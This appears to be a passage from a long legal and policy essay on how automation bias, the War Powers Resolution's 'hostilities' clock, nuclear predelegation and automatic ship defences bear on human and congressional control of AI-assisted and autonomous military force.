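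The exclusion has a sensible basis, because someone who receives a recommendation can reject it and answers for accepting it. But this safeguard works only if that person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. At a congressional hearing in September, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button "alone does not demonstrate the control", as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She argued that the person approving a strike often lacks the information, time or means to challenge the software.

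Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

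Officers in a headquarters may not behave like students in a laboratory. Horowitz, who had overseen the directive's 2023 rewrite, and Lauren Kahn ran a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. These subjects were not soldiers either, but the result suggests that a short course in how Maven works could make its users trust it too much.

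A faster pace makes the problem worse. Suppose ten officers each spend ten hours a day reviewing targets. If they receive 100 targets a day, they have an hour for each one. If software raises the number to 1,000 and nobody adds reviewers, they have six minutes. That is enough to check that the coordinates match the file, but probably not to obtain a new satellite image and compare it with the old one. In both cases, the records would show a human approval for every strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators in practice have an "exceedingly small" window for review.

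Reviewers also need to catch many errors. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and the software has probably improved. They also have little to do with Minab, where the database had the building's location right and the mistake was about its use.

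If CNN's account is correct, the commanders at Minab overrode accurate warnings from the software rather than trusting it too much. The remedy for too much trust, or automation bias, is to give reviewers the time and information to disagree with the machine, but that would not have helped officers who were determined to move faster than its warnings allowed. Some targeting experts want more automation, such as a check of each target against public maps. That might well have found the school, but it would only have produced another warning that commanders could override.

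A stronger safeguard would block a target until someone had checked it against recent imagery, and only an officer above the commander could waive the check. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". Congress could require this safeguard without choosing targets, because it would be a general rule about evidence.

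### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth wants commanders to make more of the decisions about machines. On September 30, 2026, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to speed up the armed forces' adoption of drones and robots (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). He cited Ukraine, whose forces adapt their drones quickly, and said that the command would "fuse procurement with operations". A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up, and each service will form a component of it (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

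Under its memo of November 30, the team was to send instructions to the forces by December 4, consult Congress on the new command's powers by December 31, and nominate a commander by January 7, 2027. The command should be ready to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

The "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants for the new command would combine roles that the American military usually separates. The services, such as the Army and Navy, recruit and train people and buy equipment, while combatant commands use those forces to fight. Special Operations Command does some of both. It has its own budget, trains its forces and buys equipment specific to their missions. The new command would have a similar mix of powers, but for a kind of weapon that every service uses.

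Under section 161 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the military, the President establishes unified combatant commands (those that draw on more than one service) through the defense secretary, with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. This suggests that a new command doesn't require authorization by statute, though Vincent reported that it does. The President must notify Congress within 60 days of creating one, except during hostilities or when they are imminent. With Iran still attacking American forces in November, the President might invoke that exception.

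The three precedents show how the work has divided in practice:

| Command | What the executive did | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Special Operations | Resisted the idea, then opened the command in 1987 | Ordered its creation in 1986 and gave it budget and purchasing powers by statute |
| Cyber | Defense Secretary Robert Gates created it in 2009 beneath Strategic Command; President Trump raised it to a full combatant command in 2018 | Directed the President in a 2016 statute to make it a full combatant command |
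| Space | President Reagan's administration created one in 1985, and the Pentagon abolished it in 2002; President Trump ordered a new one in 2018, which opened in 2019 | Called in 2018 for a smaller command beneath Strategic Command |

The President can probably create the Autonomous Warfare Command without Congress. The clearest precedent is Space Command, which the President made a full combatant command when the statute asked only for a subordinate one. But he probably can't give the new command everything Hegseth wants without Congress. The best precedent here is Special Operations Command, whose independence from the services depends on powers written into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defense bill would permit a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command".

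If Congress passes nothing, the Project Agincourt memo's fallback is for the secretary to delegate "available authorities". Section 113 of Title 10 lets the secretary exercise the office's powers through other people in the department, unless a law prohibits it, but he remains responsible for what they do. Hegseth could therefore give the new commander a good deal of purchasing and testing authority. He could not hand over money that Congress appropriated to the Navy, except within the transfer limits that Congress sets. He also could not appoint the commander by himself, because the Senate confirms four-star officers.

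The secretary does have authority over internal rules, including Directive 3000.09. The memo does not mention the directive, and a weapon sponsored by the new command would still need senior review under the 2023 version. But a revised directive could let the secretary delegate some of those approvals to the new commander, who would then buy the drones, decide whether they were ready and supply them to the war. The existing arrangement separates fielding from use so that an officer who urgently needs a weapon does not also decide whether it is safe. Delegation could end that separation without a vote in Congress.

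### What binds a commander

The main constraints on commanders are orders from above and liability afterwards. Rules of engagement are orders, so an officer who breaks them can face a court-martial. The rules also let superiors keep the hardest decisions for themselves. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for air strikes that planners expected to kill 30 or more civilians.

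That rule assumes someone knows the target before the attack. With the 200 radar-hunting drones, the commander knows only the box, the hours and the description of a radar. Staff could estimate civilian deaths across the whole box, but not for each radar, because nobody knows which radars the drones will strike. If a drone destroyed a radar on the roof of an apartment block, every officer involved might still have followed the rules of engagement.

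Criminal law has a similar gap. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one because it is not a person and has no intent. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake about a building is usually not a war crime, however careless it was.

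The Minab strike would be difficult to prosecute as a war crime even if the staff had been entirely human. Just Security doubts that commanders would be liable for a general failure to keep intelligence current without evidence of specific warnings. CNN's sources described warnings that the data was old, but none that identified the building as a school.

Commanders may still be liable for their own conduct. Just Security points to dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the military's criminal code, which requires only that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed through negligence or intent to perform it. Failing to check a target could qualify. The law of war also requires all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take them.

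Article 92 covers only people in uniform. A prosecutor could use it against the officer who approved the coordinates, but not against a civilian defense secretary who cut the teams that check targets, or an engineer who made a warning easy to dismiss. Negligence also depends on what a careful officer would have foreseen. If the drones passed their tests and then attacked something that no one had thought to test for, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the commander should have known. This makes it easier for officers to avoid blame when they launch weapons whose behaviour is poorly understood. One answer is to make it an offence to launch a weapon outside its tested conditions, so that a prosecutor would not have to prove that the commander could have predicted the particular mistake.

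Past cases suggest that liability is a weak deterrent. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but court-martialed none. It did, however, publish a redacted version of its investigation within seven months.

Defenders of commanders' authority can still reply that nobody else is better placed to judge a target or to cancel an attack when the situation changes. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, is harsh about Minab but accepts that premise. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, a criticism that makes sense only if the command had both the duty and the power to check.

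The argument is strong for a captain with a few drones and a view of the ground, but weaker for a headquarters approving targets by the hundred, where commanders know mostly what their staff and software show them. Commanders at both levels should still decide on use, since no legislature could do so in time, but they should not be free to skip the checks on those decisions. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that omitting target vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Yet the procedure is optional, and it remains unclear whether Central Command used it before the Minab strike.

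## The War Powers Resolution from Libya to the Iran war

Congress never authorized the war in which American forces struck 13,000 Iranian targets in a month. It had passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973 to prevent such wars. The Resolution limits how long a President can keep forces in "hostilities" without permission from Congress, and it comes closer than any other American law to giving the legislature a general say over decisions to use force. But it doesn't define hostilities, and two administrations have interpreted the word in ways that could exclude a war fought by machines.

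### How the clock is supposed to work

The Resolution sets out a sequence of duties and deadlines:

1. The President must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The text doesn't specify whom to consult or how far ahead, so a President can claim to have complied by telling a few congressional leaders that an attack is about to begin.
2. Within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where circumstances clearly point to imminent hostilities, the President must report to Congress.
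3. Sixty days after submitting that report, or after the date it was due if that is earlier, the President must stop using the forces. The exceptions are that Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the deadline, or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States.
4. The President can take up to thirty more days by certifying that the troops' safety requires it while they withdraw.
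5. Congress can order the forces out at any time.

The War Powers Resolution grants the President no authority to use force, though presidents often treat its sixty-day period as if it did.

The President must also report to Congress when sending forces "equipped for combat" into a foreign country or substantially enlarging such a force there, but these reports do not start the sixty-day clock. Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that presidents have made use of the overlap between the two kinds of report by describing a report as "consistent with" the Resolution without stating which kind it is, so they can later deny that it started the clock.

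In 1983, Congress lost its easiest way to order a withdrawal. The Resolution lets it do so by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but which never goes to the President. In *INS v. Chadha*, the House had used a similar power in immigration law to overrule the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President for signature or veto.

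The Court didn't rule on the War Powers Resolution, but lawyers now widely regard its concurrent-resolution clause as unconstitutional, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. After the ruling, Congress created a fast procedure in the Senate for joint resolutions, which the President can veto. Under the 1973 design, a simple majority of each chamber could end a war, but a President who vetoes a joint resolution now needs the support of only 34 senators to continue one.

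### How the executive has read "hostilities"

The House Foreign Affairs Committee chose the word "hostilities" in 1973 because it was broader than "armed conflict". According to the committee's report, hostilities included "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. Two years later the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower definition that seems to require the enemy to fire back. Under it, American units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces".

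In March 2011 President Obama joined a coalition that was bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. He did not ask Congress, and the sixty days ran out in May. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive normally treats as binding, thought that the deadline applied. Obama sided with other government lawyers, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended their view before the Senate in June. Koh relied on four limits in combination:

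- The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting NATO in carrying out a UN Security Council resolution.
- American troops had little exposure to harm, partly because none were on the ground.
- The risk of escalation was low, for the same reason.
- The means were limited to suppressing air defences and to Predator drone strikes on particular targets.

Uncrewed weapons make three of these limits easier to meet, since they reduce exposure, avoid the need for ground troops and count as limited means. The 200 radar-hunting drones are also meant to suppress air defences. In Libya, American drones launched 145 strikes, almost half of the American total, according to Dickinson's *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018). They kept striking until the day Gaddafi died.

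Congress objected to the campaign but did not stop it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text declaring that the operations, including drone strikes, were hostilities. The House refused to authorize the campaign by 295 votes to 123, but it also rejected a resolution ordering a withdrawal.

The second Trump administration relied on only one of Koh's limits. On September 2, 2025, the military began killing people on boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that the administration accused of smuggling drugs. The White House reported the first strike to Congress two days later, which set a deadline of November 3. Shortly before that date, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, T. Elliot Gaiser, told a small group of legislators that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes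 do not meet requirements* argued that even the broadest reading of the law covered only "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The official added that most of the strikes were carried out by drones launched from ships, too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

Koh's argument could fail if a campaign grew or threatened to escalate. The boat argument has no such limit, because the number of strikes doesn't affect the danger to the people launching them. By July 2026 the campaign had reached 66 strikes and more than 220 deaths, according to Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat quoted in the ACLU's (2026) letter to a federal judge. The ACLU was suing for the legal opinion behind the campaign. The Justice Department had explained the opinion to legislators in person but had not released it. The department had been more open about the capture of Venezuela's president,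 Nicolás Maduro. In January it published a heavily redacted opinion on that operation, according to *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026).

The executive has a serious case for reading "hostilities" narrowly. Koh pointed out that the statute doesn't define the word and that legislators in 1973 had no fixed view of what it covered. The Resolution refers to introducing "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities, which fits sending people into danger better than launching a missile from a safe distance. Congress was reacting to a war that had killed more than 50,000 Americans, and a President who risks no troops can't trap the country in quite the same way. With a fixed deadline, the enemy also knows how long it must hold out. Some presidents have gone further and denied that Congress can impose a deadline at all. Trump has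 called the requirement "totally unconstitutional", although government lawyers have grown more sceptical of that claim since Nixon's time.

The history mostly favours the broader reading. In 1973 Congress was also trying to stop the bombing of Cambodia, so Just Security doubts that legislators meant to leave out air strikes. Administrations of both parties have reported attacks from a safe distance as hostilities, including cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016. The Trump administration also says it is in an "armed conflict" with the smugglers. If so, it must also be in hostilities, because the 1973 committee chose "hostilities" as the broader term.

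### What happened to the clock in the Iran war

The war on Iran clearly put American troops at risk. By early April, 13 had died and the Pentagon had reported 380 injured, according to States Newsroom. Trump had notified Congress on March 2, so the deadline fell on May 1. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7. Defense Secretary Hegseth had told senators the day before that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire".

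The United States was still using force at sea. It had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 its forces disabled an Iranian-flagged ship with gunfire and boarded it. On May 4 the Navy began protecting merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and Iranian forces reportedly attacked the Navy more than ten times in two days. On May 7 American aircraft struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (Axios, 2026) reports that an American official said the strikes did not restart the war.

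In June, 38 Democratic senators answered Trump in a letter published by Senator Kelly's office (2026). They wrote that the clock "does not have a pause button" and that a blockade is itself an act of war. They also cited May testimony by Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, that an armed conflict still existed because of the blockade. Government watchdogs had begun a legally required review of the war, which they treated as having lasted more than sixty days (Gardenswartz and Bull, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*, 2026).

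Trump extended a practice of earlier administrations, which had treated separate clashes as separate hostilities, each with its own clock. President Biden used this reasoning for several rounds of strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. Critics call the practice "salami slicing". Earlier administrations generally used it only for clashes that could plausibly stand alone, and they reported each one to Congress. Trump applied it to a single war, during a ceasefire he was threatening to end, and Anderson found no public sign of new reports on the blockade or the fighting in the strait.

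The fighting resumed in earnest on July 7. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated July 10, which the administration regarded as opening a new sixty-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). On that theory, a President could fight for 59 days, declare a ceasefire, and then resume fighting for up to another sixty days. The second window closed in early September without authorization from Congress.

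The votes in Congress were close all year. In April a concurrent resolution to end the war failed in the House by 213 votes to 214, and a joint resolution failed in the Senate by 47 to 50. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, changed sides in that Senate vote because of the sixty-day limit. On May 19 the Senate voted 50 to 47 to take up a joint resolution. The House passed a concurrent resolution on June 3, by 215 to 208, and the Senate adopted it on June 23, by 50 to 48. Two senators did not vote, and the resolution would have failed on a tie if both had opposed it. DeCamp's *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026), on the news site Antiwar.com, noted that the two chambers had never before both passed a concurrent resolution under the 1973 law to end an unauthorized war.

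Trump called the vote "meaningless", according to Reuters' *Rebuking Trump, US Senate joins House in vote to end Iran war* (2026). After *Chadha* he was probably right about its legal force. Renewed strikes began two weeks later. The House passed another concurrent resolution on September 15. Nine days later the Senate rejected a similar measure by 49 to 50, as CBS News reported in *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. The Senate rejected the House's September resolution by 48 to 51 on November 19, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026). Republicans had lost heavily in the midterm elections just over two weeks earlier, largely because of the war.

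The deadline did not end the war, but Anderson thinks it still had some effect. It gave Republicans such as Collins a reason to break with their party even if they did not oppose the war itself. The administration also took care to claim compliance, and described the mission in the strait as temporary, defensive and separate from the war. It is hard to know how much the deadline changed what the military did, as opposed to how officials described it.

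### Weapons that may never start the clock

The Iran war exposed thousands of Americans to attack, but the 200 radar-hunting drones could fly from beyond the range of the air defences they were sent to destroy. Whether using the drones started the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock would depend on whose definition of hostilities the President used.

| Reading of "hostilities" | What starts the clock | Would the drones start it? |
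|---|---|---|
| House committee, 1973 | Fighting, or a confrontation with a clear danger of armed conflict | Yes |
| State Department, 1975 | American units exchanging fire with enemy units | Unclear, because the enemy could shoot only at the drones |
| Obama administration, 2011 | A campaign that goes beyond limits on mission, exposure, escalation and means | Probably not, if the campaign stayed small |
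| Trump administration, 2025 | Danger to American service members | No |

Under the 2025 reading, whether the Resolution applies doesn't depend on how many people the drones kill or whether anyone approves the individual strikes. A President can already rely on this reading when using remotely piloted drones, but they need a lot of staff. Dickinson reports that a single 24-hour patrol by Predator or Reaper drones can take up to 350 people, and that the Air Force was so short of drone pilots in 2015 that it announced a fatigue crisis. Autonomous drones would ease that shortage, so a President could run several such campaigns at once.

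Other parts of the law also assume crews. The executive defines forces "equipped for combat" as those with crew-served weapons, such as mortars and machine guns that take more than one person to operate. Drones that need no crew might fall outside this definition, and the President could then station hundreds of them in a foreign country without filing the report that a mortar platoon would require.

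A 2023 amendment is more useful because it requires a report after any unauthorized incident in which American forces take part in "an attack or hostilities", and a drone strike is plainly an attack. Congress should therefore learn of the strikes, but the report would not set a deadline for ending them.

Even if the drones did start the sixty-day clock, they might finish before it ran out. Delegating an area the size of Luxembourg to software for three weeks would be an enormous delegation, but it would use only about a third of the sixty days. The President could then call the use of drones in the next area a new operation.

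The exemption works best against people who cannot hit back, such as the crews of small boats. If Iran answered a drone campaign by firing missiles at American bases, service members would be in danger and the President could no longer rely on the 2025 reading.

### Do uncrewed weapons make war politically cheaper?

Dickinson argues that drones and private contractors have shifted power from Congress to the President. Because they reduce American military deaths, the public and Congress have less reason to object, and government lawyers can cite the low risk of casualties as a reason the President did not need Congress's permission. Contractors add to the effect because official military casualty figures leave them out.

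Dickinson's main cases are Kosovo, Libya and the campaign against the Islamic State that began in 2014. In Kosovo in 1999, President Clinton bombed Serbian forces for 78 days with no American combat deaths. The House split 213 to 213 on authorizing the air strikes and rejected a withdrawal by a large margin. Congress then funded the campaign. In 2011 the Office of Legal Counsel cited Kosovo in its opinion on Libya, arguing that a conflict is a war for constitutional purposes only if it is prolonged and substantial, typically with American troops facing significant risk for a long time. In Iraq and Syria, legislators let President Obama rely on the 2001 authorization against al-Qaeda and avoided a new vote.

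Research on public opinion partly supports the argument. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. Later work by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler on the Iraq war found that people tolerate casualties much better when they expect to win. If so, a war that spares American troops could still become unpopular if it went badly.

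The comparison between Iran and the boat strikes also fits this pattern. In Iran, 18 service members had died by the summer, according to a Democratic legislator quoted by Rep. John Larson's office. Both chambers voted to end the war. The boat strikes put few Americans at risk. The Senate rejected a resolution to stop them in 2025, and the strikes were still going on the following July.

But the Iran war was also far larger, and it raised prices. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat who led the push for a withdrawal, linked the war's unpopularity to food and fuel costs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. The Strait of Hormuz would not have stayed open even if software had replaced every American pilot.

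Libya is a harder case for Dickinson. No American died in combat during the air campaign, yet the House still refused to authorize it and voted 268 to 145 to rebuke Obama for not justifying it. Dickinson accepts that presidents also fought without authorization from Congress long before drones, as in Korea. The evidence supports the narrower claim that few American deaths make a war easier for Congress to leave alone, though they don't make it popular. That is still a serious problem when the law requires Congress to act before a war can end.

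Supporters of uncrewed weapons can reasonably object that the technology is meant to protect soldiers, and that it would be perverse to endanger crews to keep Congress interested. This is an equally good argument for using drones and for a War Powers Resolution clock that doesn't depend on American deaths.

### Why courts rarely decide

Presidents who misread the statute seldom lose in court, and the leading case on why arose from the Kosovo war. About five weeks into the bombing, legislators led by Tom Campbell, a California Republican, sued President Clinton. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because the legislators lacked standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that a court could remedy. The judges relied on *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that individual legislators generally cannot sue over a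 loss of power that belongs to Congress as a whole. They also noted that Congress could have banned the war or refused to fund it.

Courts can also stay out under the political question doctrine, which leaves certain disputes to the elected branches. In *Campbell*, Judge Laurence Silberman thought the meaning of "hostilities" was a political judgment unsuited to courts, but Judge David Tatel, on the same panel, thought courts could decide it.

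Anderson argues that a lawsuit has become less far-fetched. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), an earlier ruling in the passport dispute settled in 2015, the Supreme Court held that courts must decide whether a President has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. Judges had also suggested that they might step in if a President openly defied Congress as an institution. The concurrent resolution of June 2026 was stronger evidence of such defiance than anything the plaintiffs in *Campbell* had, but the Senate's votes in September and November weakened that evidence.

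A plaintiff would still need standing. Congress as an institution has a better claim to it than individual members do, and in July two Democrats introduced a resolution to make the House sue, according to *Larson, Meeks File Resolution to Enforce War Powers Resolution in Court* (2026), from Rep. John Larson's office. States might sue over costs such as refunding tuition to students whom the military calls up. Owners of seized ships might also bring a challenge, as they did in the *Prize Cases*, but Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution* reports that the government had so far avoided steps that would let them do so.

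The strongest individual plaintiffs are service members whom an illegal war puts in danger. Courts repeatedly heard their cases during the Vietnam War, but professional soldiers now have careers to protect, and the military can defeat a claim by reassigning the plaintiff. An autonomous campaign may have no such plaintiff. If the drones fly from a ship that no enemy can reach, no service members are in danger, which also keeps the clock from starting. The families of people killed abroad have an obvious injury, but American courts have been reluctant to hear their claims.

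### Defining hostilities by the force used

Congress could define "hostilities" by statute. Just Security recommends this and points to the National Security Powers Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2021. The bill would count any lethal or potentially lethal force used by or against American forces as hostilities, including remote or intermittent force, and would cut the sixty-day limit to twenty days. Under that definition, the boat strikes and the radar-hunting drones would each have started the clock on the first day.

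Under the broad definition, a ship that shot down one incoming missile would be in hostilities, and a President who faced a deadline after every such incident would soon start ignoring the deadlines. Congress could exempt the interception of incoming weapons, which would also cover the automatic defences that the Pentagon already exempts from senior review.

A clock based on launches would be better than one based on deaths. The Pentagon held its report on the Minab strike for months, so a clock triggered by a number of deaths would depend on figures that the executive controls. The military records each weapon launch, and a strike is usually hard to hide from the people it targets. The statute should also count autonomous weapons as American forces, so that lawyers can't argue they are merely equipment.

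Defining when hostilities begin would not have changed much in Iran, where Trump conceded that they had begun but claimed that they had ended. Congress would also need a rule for stopping the clock, such as sixty consecutive days without an attack, a blockade or a threat to resume. For drones, the rule could treat launches against the same enemy within a year as one operation, so that a President could not restart the clock by designating a new target area.

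## Nuclear launch and missile defence: authority given in advance

The sixty-day clock depends on somebody deciding to use force and Congress then having time to object. If a missile is seconds from a ship, or a nuclear attack has killed the President, there may be no time for even the first decision. Governments have long dealt with this through predelegation, in which a leader authorizes force in advance and sets conditions for using it. A subordinate then judges whether those conditions have arisen, whereas an autonomous weapon leaves that judgment to software.

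### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In late 1956 President Eisenhower allowed American air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the top commanders in Europe, in the Atlantic and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range nuclear bombers and missiles. This chronology comes from *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that gets government records declassified.

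One version of the orders to Strategic Air Command is public, with parts still censored, as the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. It let certain commanders use nuclear weapons in three situations:

- to defend the United States and nearby waters against an attack from the sea
- to defend American forces abroad or in international waters against the Soviet bloc and China
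- to retaliate after a nuclear attack on the United States, against "the enemy identified as responsible"

Commanders could act only when there was clearly no time to get a decision from the President or a successor, and their authority lapsed as soon as they could reach one of them. Before retaliating, they had to use procedures approved by the President to confirm that a nuclear attack had occurred. An early draft from February 1957, summarized in Wellerstein's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), also ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks and required an immediate report to the President.

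Commanders had the most freedom where the fewest civilians would die. They could decide on their own to attack bombers in the upper atmosphere, or submarines about to launch missiles, according to a 1964 summary for President Johnson that the National Security Archive obtained. In other cases they had to "make every effort" to consult the President, as far as they could without losing their forces. If the Soviet Union attacked American troops overseas but not the United States, commanders could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory.

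*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower tightened the wording of the instructions himself. He did not want the top commanders to pass their authority down without his specific approval, for instance to the general in charge of an army in Germany, because he thought that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He also sent Deputy Defense Secretary Thomas Gates to meet them and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions. A commander who hands the judgment to software passes it down, which is what Eisenhower wanted to prevent. Modern AI might interpret the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, but a meeting like the ones Gates held could not establish that it had understood.

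Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allied governments would find out and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. Congress never voted on the arrangement. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, urged him to correct the record in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson didn't. The public learned of the instructions only in the early 1980s.

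Secrecy also made mistakes in the instructions harder to correct. In 1961 Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a large Russian attack might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". By 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Kennedy left the instructions in force anyway, including during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1964 McNamara recommended an updated version.

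In October 1968, Johnson's advisers discovered a worse problem. If the President died or disappeared during an attack, the standing orders called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental, according to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012). The 1959 text had limited retaliation to the enemy responsible. "This was dangerous," Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson, who approved changes the next day. The changes allowed commanders to launch a limited response against the country responsible and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

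No commander ever used the authority, but that is weak evidence that the system was safe, because no attack ever tested it. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of predelegation still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). The government has not disclosed whether any remain today.

### Defences that fire by themselves

Warship crews also give authority in advance, but on a much smaller scale. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, searches for incoming missiles, picks out the dangerous ones, fires thousands of rounds a minute and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, directs longer-range missiles against many targets at once. Crews can require a person to approve each shot, or let the system fire at anything that meets conditions they have set,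 such as speed, height and course.

The captain decides when to switch on the automatic mode, and usually authorizes an officer on watch to do so too. The captain's authority comes from standing rules of engagement, approved by the defense secretary, which give commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or a clear intention to commit one, so nobody consults the President about a particular missile.

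A ship's crew would have no time to ask for permission to fire at an incoming missile. A missile skimming the sea just below the speed of sound comes into view of the ship's radar about 25 kilometres away and arrives some 85 seconds later. At three times the speed of sound, it arrives in about 25 seconds. The Phalanx fires only in roughly the last two kilometres, which the slower missile crosses in under seven seconds.

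Keeping these systems inactive has left ships exposed to attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles while its Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. But crews have also killed people they mistook for attackers. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Aegis had not fired by itself, and its data showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed a fighter was diving at them. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that its software had classified as a missile, killing both airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that Patriot crews followed a largely automatic procedure and that the Army had trained them to trust the software.

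Speed therefore justifies automatic fire most clearly when the target can only be a missile. The justification is weaker when the target might be a crewed aircraft, although the directive's exemptions for supervised defences cover both. These defences also protect one ship or base for a limited time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, describes earlier autonomous systems as more tightly restricted than those militaries now want, and presents the spread of modern AI into more kinds of operation as the urgent issue.

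| Arrangement | Who sets the conditions | Who or what judges that they have arisen |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions | The President | A senior commander |
| Phalanx or Aegis in automatic mode | Engineers and the ship's crew | Software, while the crew watches |
| The 200 radar-hunting drones | A commander | Software, with nobody watching |
| Automatic nuclear retaliation (hypothetical) | The President and engineers | Software |

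### Whether a machine could begin a war

Shooting down a missile rarely starts a war. A system that also struck the launcher, or a command post in the enemy's capital, could. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, examined this possibility in a 2024 paper, "Delegating War Initiation to Machines". According to the abstract and an interview in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, the argument runs as follows:

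1. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and other kinds of very fast "hyperwar" may persuade states that they need autonomous responses.
2. Some of those responses would amount to a resort to force. A nuclear command system might launch because it perceived an imminent attack, or a cyber defence might set off hidden code that physically damages the attacker's equipment.
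3. A leader who switches on such a system leaves it to decide whether the moment for force has come.
4. The leader may therefore have delegated the decision to start a war, so the country's own law on delegating force should govern the system.

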